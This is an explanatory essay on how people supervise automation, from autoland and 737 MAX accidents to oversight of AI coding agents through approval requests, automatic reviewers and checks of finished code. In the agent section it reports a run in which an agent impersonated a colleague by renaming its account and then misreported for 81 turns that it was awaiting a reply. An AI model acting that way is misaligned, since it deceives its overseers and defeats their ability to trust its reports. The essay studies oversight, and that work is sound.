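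The alerts came on at 3,730 feet. The first officer, who was flying, saw them and recognised that the aircraft was descending too fast and no longer following the glideslope. Both the manufacturer and the airline told pilots to disconnect in this situation. Instead, the pilots began discussing and preparing for a different kind of approach, because they thought they had enough height. The first officer disconnected the autopilot 67 seconds after the alerts began, about 1,000 feet below the glideslope. The crew started a go-around 26 seconds later, after descending a little further.

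The Sydney crew noticed the problem and had plenty of time, but still left the autopilot on for more than a minute. At the same rate of descent, an aircraft at 500 feet would reach the ground in only 18 seconds, so a similar delay after a beam bend near the ground would end in a crash.

Turkish Airlines Flight 1951, a Boeing 737, was approaching Amsterdam in February 2009 when its left radio altimeter, which measures height above the ground, gave a reading of minus 8 feet. According to the Dutch Safety Board (2010), the automatic throttle then reduced power to idle, as it normally does just above the runway, although the aircraft was still well short of it. AeroSafety World (2010), the Flight Safety Foundation's magazine, reports that the pilots didn't act on the falling airspeed until the stall warning went off, and then applied full power too late to recover. Five passengers and four crew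 members died.

This accident is much better described as pilots missing a fault than as pilots intervening wrongly. The automatic throttle acted as it should have if the altimeter reading had been correct, and the pilots needed to notice that this was wrong for the situation. Disconnecting it early and adding power would probably have saved the aircraft.

### How common is the case Leveson describes?

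No crew in these cases lost confidence in a sound autoland and switched it off at a dangerous moment. The commander at East Midlands disconnected by accident. At Munich and Nagoya the pilots fought the autopilot and disconnected it too late, and the Sydney crew waited more than a minute to disconnect an autopilot that was no longer following the glideslope. The pilots of Flight 1951 failed to act on a fault until the aircraft was about to stall. If anything, these crews were too slow to disconnect. An FAA review of automated cockpits that Learmount describes likewise listed "crew reluctance to disengage automation" among the factors that often appear in accidents and incidents.

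But this is weak evidence that wrong disconnections are rare, because investigators study flights that went badly. In good weather, a pilot who disconnects an autoland that is working properly will usually land by hand, and nobody has much reason to report it.

Reporting systems can miss even alarming events. The ATSB's database contained no identifiable cases of glideslope interference between 2017 and the Sydney incident, because operators aren't required to report it. After the airline asked its pilots to report such interference, it received nine reports of suspected cases on the same runway in less than five months. Using flight-tracking data, the ATSB found that another aircraft had been near the antenna in every case. If interference that misleads an autopilot can go unrecorded for years, harmless disconnections are even less likely to appear in such a database.

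Airlines' flight recordings would be a better source, because they could show how often pilots disconnect the autopilot below, say, 200 feet during a planned automatic landing. Investigators would then have to work out whether the autopilot was working properly and ask the pilots why they disconnected it.

### Should pilots keep their hands off?

People in aviation have argued for decades about how easy it should be to interrupt an automatic landing. British engineers were optimistic about the technology early on. Majendie (1963), in *Automatic Landing*, wrote that Royal Air Force aircraft had already made many thousands of successful automatic landings in all sorts of weather. Majendie worked for Smiths Aviation Division, which developed automatic flight equipment, and saw "no real conflict between man and machine". On this view, automatic landing could improve safety without changing crew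 size or the pilot's basic responsibilities.

Pilots wanted more than formal responsibility. In *Automation of the Flight Path*, Oliver, Hoagland and Terhune (1982) wrote that ALPA, the US airline pilots' union, accepted automating a flight-critical system only if pilots had enough information to evaluate its output and could take manual control. They gave automatic landing systems as an example of automation without adequate information.

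The union's condition is easier to meet than Leveson's rule, because pilots can evaluate a result without following each decision behind it. But in fog, much of their information about the result comes from the same beams the autopilot uses. At Munich, the pilots had no other sign that the beam was wrong until the aircraft began to bank just above the runway. Higher up, pilots have simple independent checks. On a 3-degree path, an aircraft should be about 300 feet up for every nautical mile left to the runway. Ten miles out, the Sydney aircraft should have been at about 3,000 feet, but it was at 2,200. The relief pilot in the seat behind was calling out distances and required altitudes, and remembered telling the others that they were too low.

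Some regulators thought that near the ground, the greater danger came from pilots interfering with the autopilot. Learmount explains that European certification rules for the A300 did not allow force on the control column to disconnect the autopilot in go-around mode, although it did so in every other mode. The rule was meant for pilots who decide to go around very late in a blind automatic landing. A startled pilot who grabbed the column then could interrupt the climb that was saving the aircraft, so the regulators wanted pilots to disconnect the autopilot only deliberately. The FAA had taken the opposite approach on the aircraft it certified, and allowed what it called "instinctive breakout", in which pushing or pulling hard enough disconnects the autopilot.

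The European rule made sense for the situation it was written for, but at Nagoya the crew had engaged go-around mode by accident and were trying to land. They pushed hard on the column, but because of the rule, this didn't disconnect the autopilot. Learmount thought the accident probably wouldn't have happened if the autopilot had disconnected. European regulators dropped the rule in March 1996.

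Making disconnection easy also carries a risk. At East Midlands, the 737's commander disconnected both autopilots with a single unintended action, and a system that was harder to switch off might have prevented the accident. The best design therefore depends partly on whether pilots are more likely to disconnect by mistake or to struggle against an autopilot they have forgotten to disconnect. We can't tell from these accidents which is more likely, because nobody knows how many accidental disconnections the European rule prevented.

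Airbus had already offered a modification that let pilots disconnect the autopilot in go-around mode by applying force to the control wheel, but only above 400 feet. The change was recommended, not mandatory, and China Airlines hadn't yet made it to this aircraft. After the crash, France, Taiwan, Japan and the United States all required it. The NTSB wanted a specified force to disconnect the autopilot at any altitude and in any mode, and the Japanese investigators made a similar recommendation.

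Boeing also set a height limit in a change to the 767 planned for release in 2027. If a disturbed signal keeps the autopilot in its holding mode for 15 seconds, the crew will see a message that an automatic landing is not available. Ten seconds later the autopilot will disconnect, but only if the aircraft is still more than 500 feet above the ground. At a normal rate of descent, pilots at that height have about 43 seconds to take over or go around. The limit probably reflects the worry behind the old European rule, that an unexpected disconnection near the ground could be more dangerous than leaving the autopilot on a little longer.

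## When do visible corrections stop people from intervening wrongly?

Leveson also claims that a display can give the pilot a reason to leave a working autopilot alone, by showing that the automation is making proper corrections. Rules about height and force can make an automatic landing harder to interrupt, but they don't give the pilot that reason.

If the control wheel swings hard to the left at 300 feet, the autopilot may be lowering a left wing that a gust has lifted, or it may be rolling a level aircraft because a failed sensor is giving it a false bank angle. The wheel moves the same way in both cases. A working autopilot often has to make large movements in rough air, so a pilot who disconnected the autopilot at every large movement would usually be disconnecting one that was working.

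### How much does a large movement prove?

Some invented figures show how weak the evidence is. Suppose one automatic approach in a thousand has a fault, and the autopilot makes a large control movement on 90 percent of the faulty approaches and 5 percent of the sound ones. A display then shows whether the error, meaning the aircraft's distance from its intended path, is shrinking or growing. After a large movement, the error shrinks in 10 percent of the faulty cases and 95 percent of the sound ones. Otherwise it grows. In 100,000 approaches, that gives:

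| What the pilot sees | Faulty | Sound | Chance of a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 100 | 99,900 | 0.1% |
| A large movement | 90 | 4,995 | 1.8% |
| A large movement and a shrinking error | 9 | 4,745 | 0.2% |
| A large movement and a growing error | 81 | 250 | 25% |

This is Bayes' theorem worked out in counts. A large movement is 18 times as common on a faulty approach as on a sound one, so seeing one multiplies the odds of a fault by 18. But those odds were so low that a fault is still unlikely. The display helps by separating the 5,085 approaches with a large movement into a big group that is almost certainly fine and a small group that deserves attention.

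Even when the error is growing, three in four of these autopilots are sound, so whether to disconnect depends on how much harm each mistake would do. With a growing error, disconnecting is the better choice if leaving a faulty autopilot on would do more than about three times as much harm as disconnecting a sound one. With a shrinking error, it would have to do more than 500 times as much harm. For a pilot who sees only the large movement, and may not know whether the error is growing or shrinking, the threshold is about 55 times.

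Looking again a few seconds later can help. If the error is still growing, and a growing error is again 18 times as common with a fault as without one, the chance of a fault rises from 25 percent to about 85 percent. In practice the chance rises less, because one long gust can make the error grow on both looks.

*Failure detection by pilots during automatic landing* reports experiments and a model that describes a pilot's monitoring in similar terms. The pilot predicts what the instruments should read, compares this with the actual readings, and adds up the differences over time before deciding that something has failed. The model also accounts for readings becoming less certain as the pilot divides attention among several instruments. A pilot who monitors this way won't react to a single jolt, but needs a prediction to compare the readings with.

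### Tests with landing displays

Leveson's claim doesn't seem to have a published experiment behind it. A direct test would count how often pilots needlessly took over from a working autopilot in rough air, with and without a display of its corrections. It would also have to include some real faults, because a display could reduce needless takeovers simply by making pilots reluctant to take over.

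NASA came close to running this test. In *Comparison of Pilots' Situational Awareness While Monitoring Autoland Approaches*, Kramer and Busquets (2000) had eight airline pilots monitor automatic approaches in a simulator. The pilots could press one button to report concern and another to disconnect the autopilot and fly by hand. The researchers added turbulence to make faults harder to tell from the normal effects of gusts.

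Each pilot used four displays. The first was a conventional set of instruments with a head-up display, which projects flight information over the view ahead. Pilots used it in simulated clear weather because they had to find the runway by eye. The other three were for poor visibility and added an outline of the runway from a simulated sensor. The second display put this outline on the head-up display, and the third fitted it into the main flight instrument. The fourth, the most elaborate, showed a wide picture of the outside world with the intended path drawn as a tunnel.

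The tunnel display let pilots see at a glance where the aircraft was supposed to be. When the navigation system placed the runway 75 feet to one side of its real position, pilots using this display reported concern about 30 seconds sooner and took over about 23 seconds sooner than with either head-up display. With a 300-foot error, pilots were about 13 seconds faster with either the tunnel display or the squeezed picture than with the head-up displays, after the researchers left out one pilot with an extreme result.

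When the autopilot began to swing above and below the glideslope, pilots using the squeezed picture took 3.6 seconds longer to report concern than with the other displays and 5.2 seconds longer to take over, by which time the aircraft was about 60 feet lower. Kramer and Busquets thought the picture's small size made small deviations hard to see.

The display made no clear difference for some faults. In one of these, the autopilot gradually stopped following the flight director, the part of the system that works out how the aircraft should pitch and bank. Pilots noticed this about equally quickly with all four displays.

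These results show how soon pilots noticed real faults. A display that makes pilots take over sooner when something is wrong might also make them take over more often when nothing is. Kramer and Busquets could have checked this, because they included normal approaches so that pilots wouldn't expect a fault every time. A typical session had 16 normal approaches out of 69, so the eight pilots probably flew about 128 normal approaches in all. But the researchers took no measurements on them. Counting the needless takeovers with each display would have tested Leveson's claim directly.

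The pilots did miss 7 of 24 problems in a surprise test that each took once. Three things went wrong in quick succession, then the screen went blank and a researcher asked what had happened. All eight pilots noticed the loss of the glideslope signal, which raised a warning flag, but at least four missed the autopilot's departure from the flight director's guidance. Both pilots who took the test with the tunnel display missed that departure, although the pilots as a group had ranked that display easiest for monitoring the autopilot. Two pilots are too few to judge a display by, but the result is a good reason not to rely on pilots' preferences alone.

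The FAA's 1968 simulator study reports false alarms, which it defined as calling out a failure that didn't exist. On the approaches used to test autopilot failures, Vreuls and colleagues counted three false alarms with no added warning system, five with a general caution light, and one with a panel that showed whether pitch or roll had failed. They suspected that pilots with only the caution light were guessing, which made them miss slightly fewer failures but report more that didn't exist.

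With numbers this small, the pattern could easily be due to chance. The panel also showed the fault itself rather than a correction in progress, and it was never wrong. Still, the pattern is consistent with a vague warning only making people more ready to act, while specific information helps them avoid both kinds of error.

### Pilots judging an approach from a picture

Another NASA experiment counted both missed problems and needless rejections, though the pilots were flying by hand. In *Pilot Performance With a Simulated ILS-Independent Pictorial Display*, Palmer and Wempe had six airline pilots fly simulated approaches using a picture of the runway that didn't depend on the landing system's radio beams. At 100 feet, the pilots had to say whether the aircraft was within set limits of height and sideways position.

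| | Pilot judged it inside the limits | Pilot judged it outside the limits |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft inside the limits | 225 | 23 |
| Aircraft outside the limits | 19 | 19 |

The pilots accepted half of the bad approaches and rejected 9 percent of the good ones. Because good approaches were much more common, 23 of the 42 approaches that pilots rejected were within limits. If pilots monitoring an autoland made the same judgments, more than half of their interventions would be unnecessary.

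All the bad approaches were too high or too low, and pilots made no mistakes about sideways position. The researchers attributed this to the scale of the picture, which showed a height error of 0.3 degrees, the limit, as only 0.15 degrees at the pilot's eye. A standard glideslope indicator magnifies such errors about four times as much. The pilots generally thought they had judged accurately.

Some of the apparent mistakes may have been reasonable. Two pilots explained that they sometimes accepted an approach if they felt they could land well from it, or if it was nearly within limits and they were correcting in the right direction. They considered where the aircraft was going, while the researchers scored only where it was at that moment. Leveson wants supervisors to judge automatic corrections in much the same way as these pilots. An experiment on her claim would therefore have to score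 what happened next, since a pilot who leaves a shrinking error alone may be right even if the aircraft is briefly outside its limits.

One version of the display marked the point on the ground that the aircraft was heading for and showed lights indicating whether the aircraft was too high or low. In turbulence, 1,520 metres from the runway, the typical spread in height error was 4.8 metres with this version and 7.8 metres with the simplest one. This advantage largely disappeared closer to the runway, and the pilots' judgments at 100 feet were no better. Information that helps someone steer may not be enough to help them decide whether to continue.

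### Seeing the error and the effort together

A visible correction can help a supervisor only if they know the automation's goal and can see both the remaining error and how much correction the automation is applying. On Flight 006, the autopilot kept the error small by applying more and more correction, so a display of the error alone would have been reassuring for the first minute. A display of the correction alone would be just as misleading in a gust.

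Together, they distinguish several situations that look alike when the pilot can see only one of them:

| Error | Effort | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Shrinking | Large, then easing | A proper correction, for example to a gust |
| Small | Growing steadily | Silent compensation for a fault |
| Growing | Small | The autopilot has stopped responding |
| Growing | At its limit | The disturbance is too strong for the autopilot |
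| Growing | Large and in the wrong direction | The autopilot is causing the error |

These are only likely explanations. A long, steady crosswind can also require steady effort when nothing is faulty, and an autopilot that has just begun to respond to a gust may briefly show a growing error. The table is most useful when the supervisor can watch for a few seconds.

Controls that move with the automation show its corrections without taking up screen space. Many Boeing aircraft have control columns and thrust levers that move as the automatic systems make corrections, while the sidesticks and thrust levers on most Airbus aircraft stay still. In the Delft icing experiment, pilots who kept their hands on a moving column usually noticed the problem before the stall.

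The pilots tested by Vreuls and colleagues likewise missed far fewer of the autopilot failures that moved the controls. But those failures also pushed the aircraft off its path, so pilots had other cues besides the moving controls. A fair comparison would give pilots the same failure in the same cockpit, once with moving controls and once with fixed ones.

Even so, people can see a control move without knowing whether the movement is right. The thrust levers on the 737 move with the automatic throttle, so the pilots of Turkish Airlines Flight 1951 could see them go back to idle. But the crew had joined the glideslope from above and needed to lose speed, so idle power looked normal at first. To find the fault, they had to connect the lever position with the falling airspeed.

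How a display shows change also matters. *Safety-Guided Design* recommends pointers and scales with marked limits over bare numbers, because people find it hard to see a trend in digits that keep going up and down. With digits, a pilot has to remember one reading and compare it with the next. If the readings are two seconds apart, an aircraft on a normal descent loses about 24 feet between them. With a trend arrow or a predicted path, the pilot doesn't have to make this comparison.

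Close to the ground, even a clear sign may come too late to use. In the FAA study, the researchers sometimes kept the autopilot from starting the flare at 50 feet, and the only warning on the display was that a small flare light didn't come on. Vreuls and colleagues concluded that such lights were inadequate as fault warnings below 200 feet. Higher up, a pilot can use these lights to see that the automation has moved to its next task, but near the ground the pilot would have to notice a missing light and act on it within a few seconds.

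### Drivers, explanations and unwarranted trust

Drivers using adaptive cruise control face a slower version of the same problem. The system keeps a set distance from the car ahead, but its braking power is limited and rain can affect its sensors. In a 2007 simulator study, Bobbie Seppelt and John Lee gave drivers a continuous display of how many seconds behind the car ahead they were and how quickly they were closing on it. In traffic, drivers with the display relied on the system more appropriately and often switched it off before it reached its limits. They also braked faster and more consistently when the system couldn't brake hard enough.

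The study is good evidence that people can use continuous feedback to take over at the right time. It is less direct evidence that feedback stops them from taking over at the wrong time, because it mainly tested situations in which drivers needed to act. But a driver who can see how much margin remains has less reason to switch the system off just because the car ahead has slowed down.

Explaining the automation in advance can also affect whether people reject it. In 2003 Mary Dzindolet and colleagues had students look for a camouflaged soldier in photographs, with help from an automatic aid. After seeing the aid make mistakes, students distrusted it even when it was reliable, unless the researchers had explained why it might err. This supports part of Leveson's argument, since people seem less likely to reject a good machine over an error they understand. However, the explanation increased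 trust and reliance even when neither was warranted.

People can learn from this kind of explanation why a machine sometimes fails, but not whether it is failing now. A pilot who has learned that autopilots roll sharply in gusts may leave a good autopilot on more often, but may also excuse a sharp roll caused by a fault. In the worked example, that pilot has learned why 4,995 sound approaches had a large movement. To tell these from the 90 faulty approaches, the pilot still needs to see whether the error is shrinking.

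More recent research covers a wider range of machines under the name "automation transparency", which usually means showing people what the automation is doing, why, and sometimes what it predicts will happen next. A 2022 review by Koen van de Merwe, Steven Mallam and Salman Nazir found promising effects on people's understanding of the situation and their performance, generally without extra mental workload. This held both for people supervising automation and for those responding to its proposals.

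That is encouraging, because designers might reasonably worry that more information would slow down a busy supervisor. But good overall performance could come from catching more faults, making fewer needless interventions, or accepting good advice more quickly. A supervisor who accepted all the advice would also do well in an experiment where the automation was nearly always right. The important results for Leveson's claim are those that count missed faults and wrong interventions separately.

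### Where the display gets its information

The worked example assumed that the display showed the aircraft's true error. Suppose the display instead used the same sensor as the autopilot. If that sensor failed, the autopilot would act on the false reading and the displayed error would seem to shrink, perhaps in 95 percent of cases, the same rate as when there is no fault. A shrinking error would then not help the pilot tell whether there was a fault, and the chance of a fault would stay at 1.8 percent. A pilot who believed the display would put that chance at 0.2 percent, about a ninth of the true figure.

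A few pages after her claim about visible corrections, Leveson adds in *Safety-Guided Design* that supervisors need information independent of the automation to monitor it properly. Her example is the North American air-defence headquarters at Cheyenne Mountain, where bad data several times led a computer to indicate that the United States was under nuclear attack. The staff checked directly with the satellites and radars, which were working and had detected no missiles. If the staff had been able to see sensor data only through the computer, they would have had no way to find the error. Leveson says designers are now removing many such direct connections because they mistakenly think the computer displays are enough.

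The independent source also has to keep working after the failure. Leveson describes a DC-10 that lost an engine and its mounting from one wing. The damage made the slats, movable surfaces at the front of the wing, retract on that side. It also disabled the warnings that would have alerted the crew to this and to the approaching stall. She thinks the crew might have saved the aircraft with this information.

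A display that freezes when it fails can falsely reassure operators. At one nuclear power plant, engineers replaced an old alarm display with a digital one that did the same job. The old display's screens went blank when it failed, so operators knew immediately, but the new one's screens froze and continued to show the last state of the plant. An operator could easily have thought the plant was steady because the display wasn't changing. A clock or other moving mark would at least have shown whether the screen was still updating.

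Engineers have tried to give pilots a separate view of automatic aircraft landings since the 1960s. Karmarkar and Sorensen (1976), in *Information and Display Requirements for Independent Landing Monitors*, describe three attempts. In 1961, Bendix tested a system that used transponders on the ground to create an image of the runway. The aircraft's gyroscopes weren't accurate enough to keep the image steady and aligned with the real runway, and pilots found the moving second runway distracting.

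Lockheed later worked on a radar picture of the runway that was independent of the autoland. One of its main purposes was to boost pilots' confidence in automatic landings in very poor visibility, which is close to the effect Leveson describes. Lockheed didn't complete it, partly because nobody had settled what role it should play.

McDonnell Douglas's monitor instead used information from the autoland to predict where the aircraft would touch down, and helped the pilot decide whether to continue. A predicted touchdown point is a good way to show whether a correction is working, because the pilot can compare it directly with the runway. But airlines didn't widely adopt the monitor. Because it was connected to the autoland, engineers found it hard to guarantee that a problem in the monitor wouldn't affect the autoland.

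Karmarkar and Sorensen treat needless disconnection as a safety problem in its own right. They call it a "nuisance disconnect" when an odd combination of signals or a failure in the monitoring equipment disconnects an autoland that is working perfectly. The pilot must then land by hand or go around, and either could end in an accident. Their analysis counts these accidents alongside those caused by real faults. A worried pilot who disconnected a working autoland would leave the aircraft in the same position as the equipment does in these cases.

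An independent display can cause wrong interventions as well as prevent them. When the monitor and the autoland disagree, the pilot can't tell which is wrong, just as a system with two autopilots can't identify the faulty one. If the monitor and the autoland were equally likely to fail, the monitor would be at fault in half of their disagreements. Vreuls and colleagues concluded that a monitor has to be more reliable than the system it checks. They added that this favours simple monitors, although checking every part of a landing tends to make them complicated.

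A rough independent check may therefore be enough, such as comparing distance with altitude on the Sydney approach. It could reveal a large error long before the plane reaches the runway, though not a small one just above it. It also doesn't require another complicated system that might itself be wrong.

### The 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX accidents show that a moving control may help little when the crew don't know what is moving it. *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents*, by Barshi, Degani and colleagues, focuses on Lion Air Flight 610, which crashed in October 2018. Software called MCAS could lower the aircraft's nose by changing the angle of the horizontal stabiliser, the fixed-looking surface at the tail. Boeing had added MCAS to make the MAX handle like the previous model, but the pilots of Flight 610 didn't know it existed.

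A sensor on the left side of the aircraft was giving a false angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. As the aircraft took off, the captain's control column began to shake continuously, warning of a stall. Alerts also showed that the left and right airspeed and altitude readings differed. The crew then retracted the flaps, which allowed MCAS to act, and it started to push the nose down because of the same false reading.

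The 737 has a trim wheel in the cockpit connected by cables to the stabiliser, so the crew could see the wheel turn with every MCAS correction. But the autopilot and another automatic system also move the stabiliser, so a turning wheel isn't unusual. The pilots didn't know about MCAS, so although they could see that something was changing the trim, they couldn't tell why or when it would happen again.

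The usual way of testing a suspicion was also misleading. If the autopilot drives the stabiliser the wrong way, moving the column the opposite way normally triggers a switch that stops it. Boeing disabled this switch while MCAS was active, because MCAS was meant to work when the pilot was pulling back. Pulling back could therefore stop one automatic movement but have no effect on another that looked identical. As Barshi and colleagues point out, the system was completely predictable to its designers but not to a pilot who couldn't tell which part of it was acting.

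The captain kept the aircraft flying by using a thumb switch to raise the nose after each of 21 MCAS activations, but he didn't mention this to the first officer. When he handed over control, he didn't explain how much he had been trimming. The first officer didn't correct enough, and the aircraft dived into the sea. Barshi and colleagues think the captain may not have been fully aware of the corrections he was making.

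MCAS was acting wrongly here and the pilots needed to stop it, so a display that made its corrections look proper could have made matters worse. A display that used the left sensor would probably have shown the nose much too high and MCAS bringing it down. To be useful, it would have had to show that the two sensors disagreed and that MCAS was acting on one of them.

Barshi and colleagues suggest making the difference between the systems visible through a prominent message, an alert or training. Training alone may not be enough, since the crew of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 had supposedly learned about MCAS and reviewed the procedure for disabling it before their plane crashed.

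## Can people follow AI agents that work faster than they can read?

The crew of Lion Air Flight 610 could see the trim wheel turning but couldn't tell what was turning it. An AI agent gives its supervisor far more to look at, much of it in plain language. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes an agent as a large language model that runs in a loop, planning a step, acting, observing the outcome and repeating.

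Suppose a programmer asks an agent to fix a bug in an online shop. The agent searches the code, edits some files, runs the tests and reports that the bug is gone. The programmer can watch these actions scroll past and read the reasoning the model writes as it works, called its chain of thought. The agent stops to ask for approval before some actions, and the programmer can inspect the finished code.

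An autopilot holding an altitude has one target value, which the pilot can compare with the altimeter. The programmer has no such value to check. A change may fix the fault but break refunds, and two good programmers may disagree about whether the change is acceptable. A display that shows the error shrinking could help a pilot leave a working autopilot alone, but it has no obvious counterpart for code, because nobody can measure from moment to moment how far the code is from being right.

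Some actions are also hard to undo. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) sampled nearly a million actions by the agents of Anthropic's customers. About 0.8 percent of them, such as sending an email to a customer, appeared irreversible. Anthropic's own model, Claude, classified the actions, and some of them may have been simulated. At that rate, an agent that takes 500 actions a day would take about four irreversible ones, scattered among the rest.

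### Mistakes that surface late

In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) traced 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems back to where each mistake began. The median mistake occurred 18 percent of the way through the run, and the median gap between mistake and symptom was 67 percent of the run. In a 100-step run with both median values, the mistake would occur at about step 18 and the symptom at about step 85. The length of the gap depends partly on how the researchers defined the symptom, which was the faulty final answer or the end of the run.

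A supervisor might have caught many of these mistakes sooner. In 72 percent of the runs, the log contained evidence against the mistake before the failure, but in 88 percent of those runs no agent acted on it. These figures come from a language model's reading of the logs, and people might have judged some logs differently.

In one run that Wang and colleagues describe, an agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, on the company's chat where to find some code. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was still waiting for a reply. The run took 22 minutes and 98 actions, or about one action every 13 seconds, so a person could have kept up. But a supervisor who missed the renaming would have seen only an agent waiting for an answer, which is reasonable behavior.

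Reading the whole log afterwards isn't practical for long runs. Wang and colleagues left out seven logs of more than 200,000 characters because no person or model reads that much in one pass. Someone reading 250 words a minute would need more than two hours to finish one that long, without stopping to think.

### Approving one action at a time

The most direct way to keep an agent at a human pace is to make it wait for a person. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed people working on 86 agent systems in use or on trial between July and October 2025. Of these systems, 68 percent ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. Two thirds could take minutes or longer to respond, so there was little need for many of them to work faster than their supervisors could follow.

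The researchers recruited participants through their own networks and events, and they warn against treating the percentages as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. The survey is also more than a year old. A ten-step limit guarantees that a person gets a turn but doesn't ensure that they examine those steps.

Coding agents provide better evidence about how people respond when asked for approval. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked users for permission by default before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users approved 93 percent of these requests. Anthropic calls this approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they are approving. By August, the figure had reached 97 percent, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

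A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, since nearly all the requests may have been safe. To find out whether people are reading the requests, someone has to plant a dangerous one. Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were in a study but not what it measured. Partway through each session, one approval request showed a clearly dangerous command, and the testers refused it only 13.6 percent of the time. The refusal rate was about 17 percent when the command came early in a session, but only about 5 percent when it came after 50 or more requests.

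The drop looks like the vigilance decrement, though fatigue may not explain all of it. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the early and late figures come from different people, and those who got through 50 requests may have clicked faster from the start. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they may have cared less about the damage.

Anthropic published the study to support replacing most approval requests with an automatic reviewer, which blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The company had an interest in that result, but the gap between the reviewer and the testers is very large. The testers had refused only six of the 116 dangerous commands that the reviewer let through, so people approving requests in this way would have added little even as a second check.

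### Do people wrongly stop agents?

Anthropic did not say how many safe commands its testers refused. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) reports both how often people approved dangerous commands and how often they refused safe ones. Its data are 409,000 decisions from a browser game in which players approve or deny a coding agent's commands under time pressure.

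Players missed about a third of the threats and also blocked many safe commands. The refusal rate was 45 percent for a command to clear out old build files, 59 percent for one to switch to a company's internal software source, and 43 percent for one to free a network port by stopping the program using it. Wauters chose these as examples of over-blocking, so they probably overstate how often players blocked safe commands in general. Thirty-five percent of players caught every threat, but only 21 percent did so while blocking no more than one in five safe commands.

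The players caught threats much more often than Anthropic's testers did, probably because about a third of the commands they saw were dangerous and they knew to expect some. Someone who expects an attack every few seconds has good reason to refuse anything unfamiliar. In ordinary work, almost all refusals made out of that habit would be mistakes. If one command in a thousand were dangerous and a supervisor refused 3 percent of all commands, as Claude Code's users did, at least 29 of every 30 refusals would block a harmless command. Some of those refusals would still be sensible, because a harmless command can be a poor way to do the job.

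The game is therefore weak evidence about how often people wrongly stop agents at work. The studies of real agents described here mostly measure which actions people allow. Usage records show when someone refused or interrupted an agent, but not whether the agent would have done better if left alone. Wrongly stopping an agent also usually does less harm than disconnecting an autoland at 200 feet, since the agent can often wait or try another way. Stopping it halfway through moving a database could do more damage.

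### Switching off the questions

Leveson worried that supervisors would switch the automation off, but users of coding agents often leave the agent running and switch off its approval requests instead. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes this happening at OpenAI, which makes the coding agent Codex. Frequent requests frustrate users and often make long background sessions impossible, so users switch to a mode with full access and no enforced limits.

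Anthropic found in Claude Code's records that a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. About 62 percent of users had at some point either used that mode or told the agent to stop asking about commands of a certain type. These users seem to have trusted the agent enough to find its questions a nuisance, rather than to have lost confidence in it.

Experienced users manually approve actions less often and interrupt the agent more often. In Anthropic's study of autonomy, people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approvals in about 20 percent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 percent. Interruptions rose from 5 percent of turns among people with about ten sessions to around 9 percent among more experienced users, where a turn runs from when the agent starts working until it next stops.

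Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to watching and stepping in when necessary. That would resemble how a pilot supervises an autopilot. The interpretation is plausible, but an agent that doesn't pause for approval also gives its user more chances to interrupt. People who reach 750 sessions may also have differed from other users from the start. The study didn't measure whether the interruptions caught mistakes.

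By Claude's classification, the most common reason people interrupted, at 32 percent, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Another 17 percent interrupted because the agent was slow, had hung or was doing too much. Interrupting an agent because it is too slow is almost the reverse of the problem in Leveson's rule.

OpenAI has also moved to automatic review. Trębacz and colleagues give an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions inside the company, 720 of which would have needed a person's approval under the old settings. With a second agent reviewing those 720, only three still had to go to the user. The user can give each of three requests much more thought than each of 720, but no longer sees the other 717.

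### Checking the finished work

A supervisor can also let the agent finish and then check its work. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested how well this works with 36 people who knew at least the basics of the programming language Python. Each used a coding agent on six short tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed the checks that came with the task in two, and had a silent defect in the other two, meaning it was wrong but passed the checks. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

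One task was to add up a customer's charges. The defective code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Running the supplied example wouldn't necessarily reveal this, and neither would a test with a cancelled charge. A test with a charge followed by an equal refund would reveal it, because the balance should be zero.

People fixed the defect in 28 of the 71 silent-defect tasks with a usable result:

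| How far the person got | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Added general checks, such as rerunning the example | 23 |
| Tested for a plausible problem, but the wrong one | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but misread it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but didn't manage to fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

Few people missed defects for lack of effort. In most of the misses they did extra checking that could not have exposed the defect, and in nine they had the evidence in front of them and still didn't fix it. In 79 percent of the misses, people rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5, and average confidence was almost as high when they had missed a defect as when they had fixed one.

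The agent's speed can't explain much of this. The code didn't change while people examined it, and they moved on when they were satisfied. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 on the others, though some of the extra time presumably went into fixing it. They mostly lacked an idea of what might be wrong. In Leveson's terms, they had trouble with the manner of the agent's work more than its rate.

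More skilled programmers fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17 percent, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced programmers 57 percent, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

These were small exercises with planted defects, and some participants said they would have checked more carefully if the stakes had been higher. Real projects also contain far more code to check. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, write that the volume of code from AI systems quickly exceeds what people can oversee thoroughly. They did not measure this, but a supervisor who needs ten minutes to check one function will fall behind an agent that writes dozens an hour.

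### When there is no right answer

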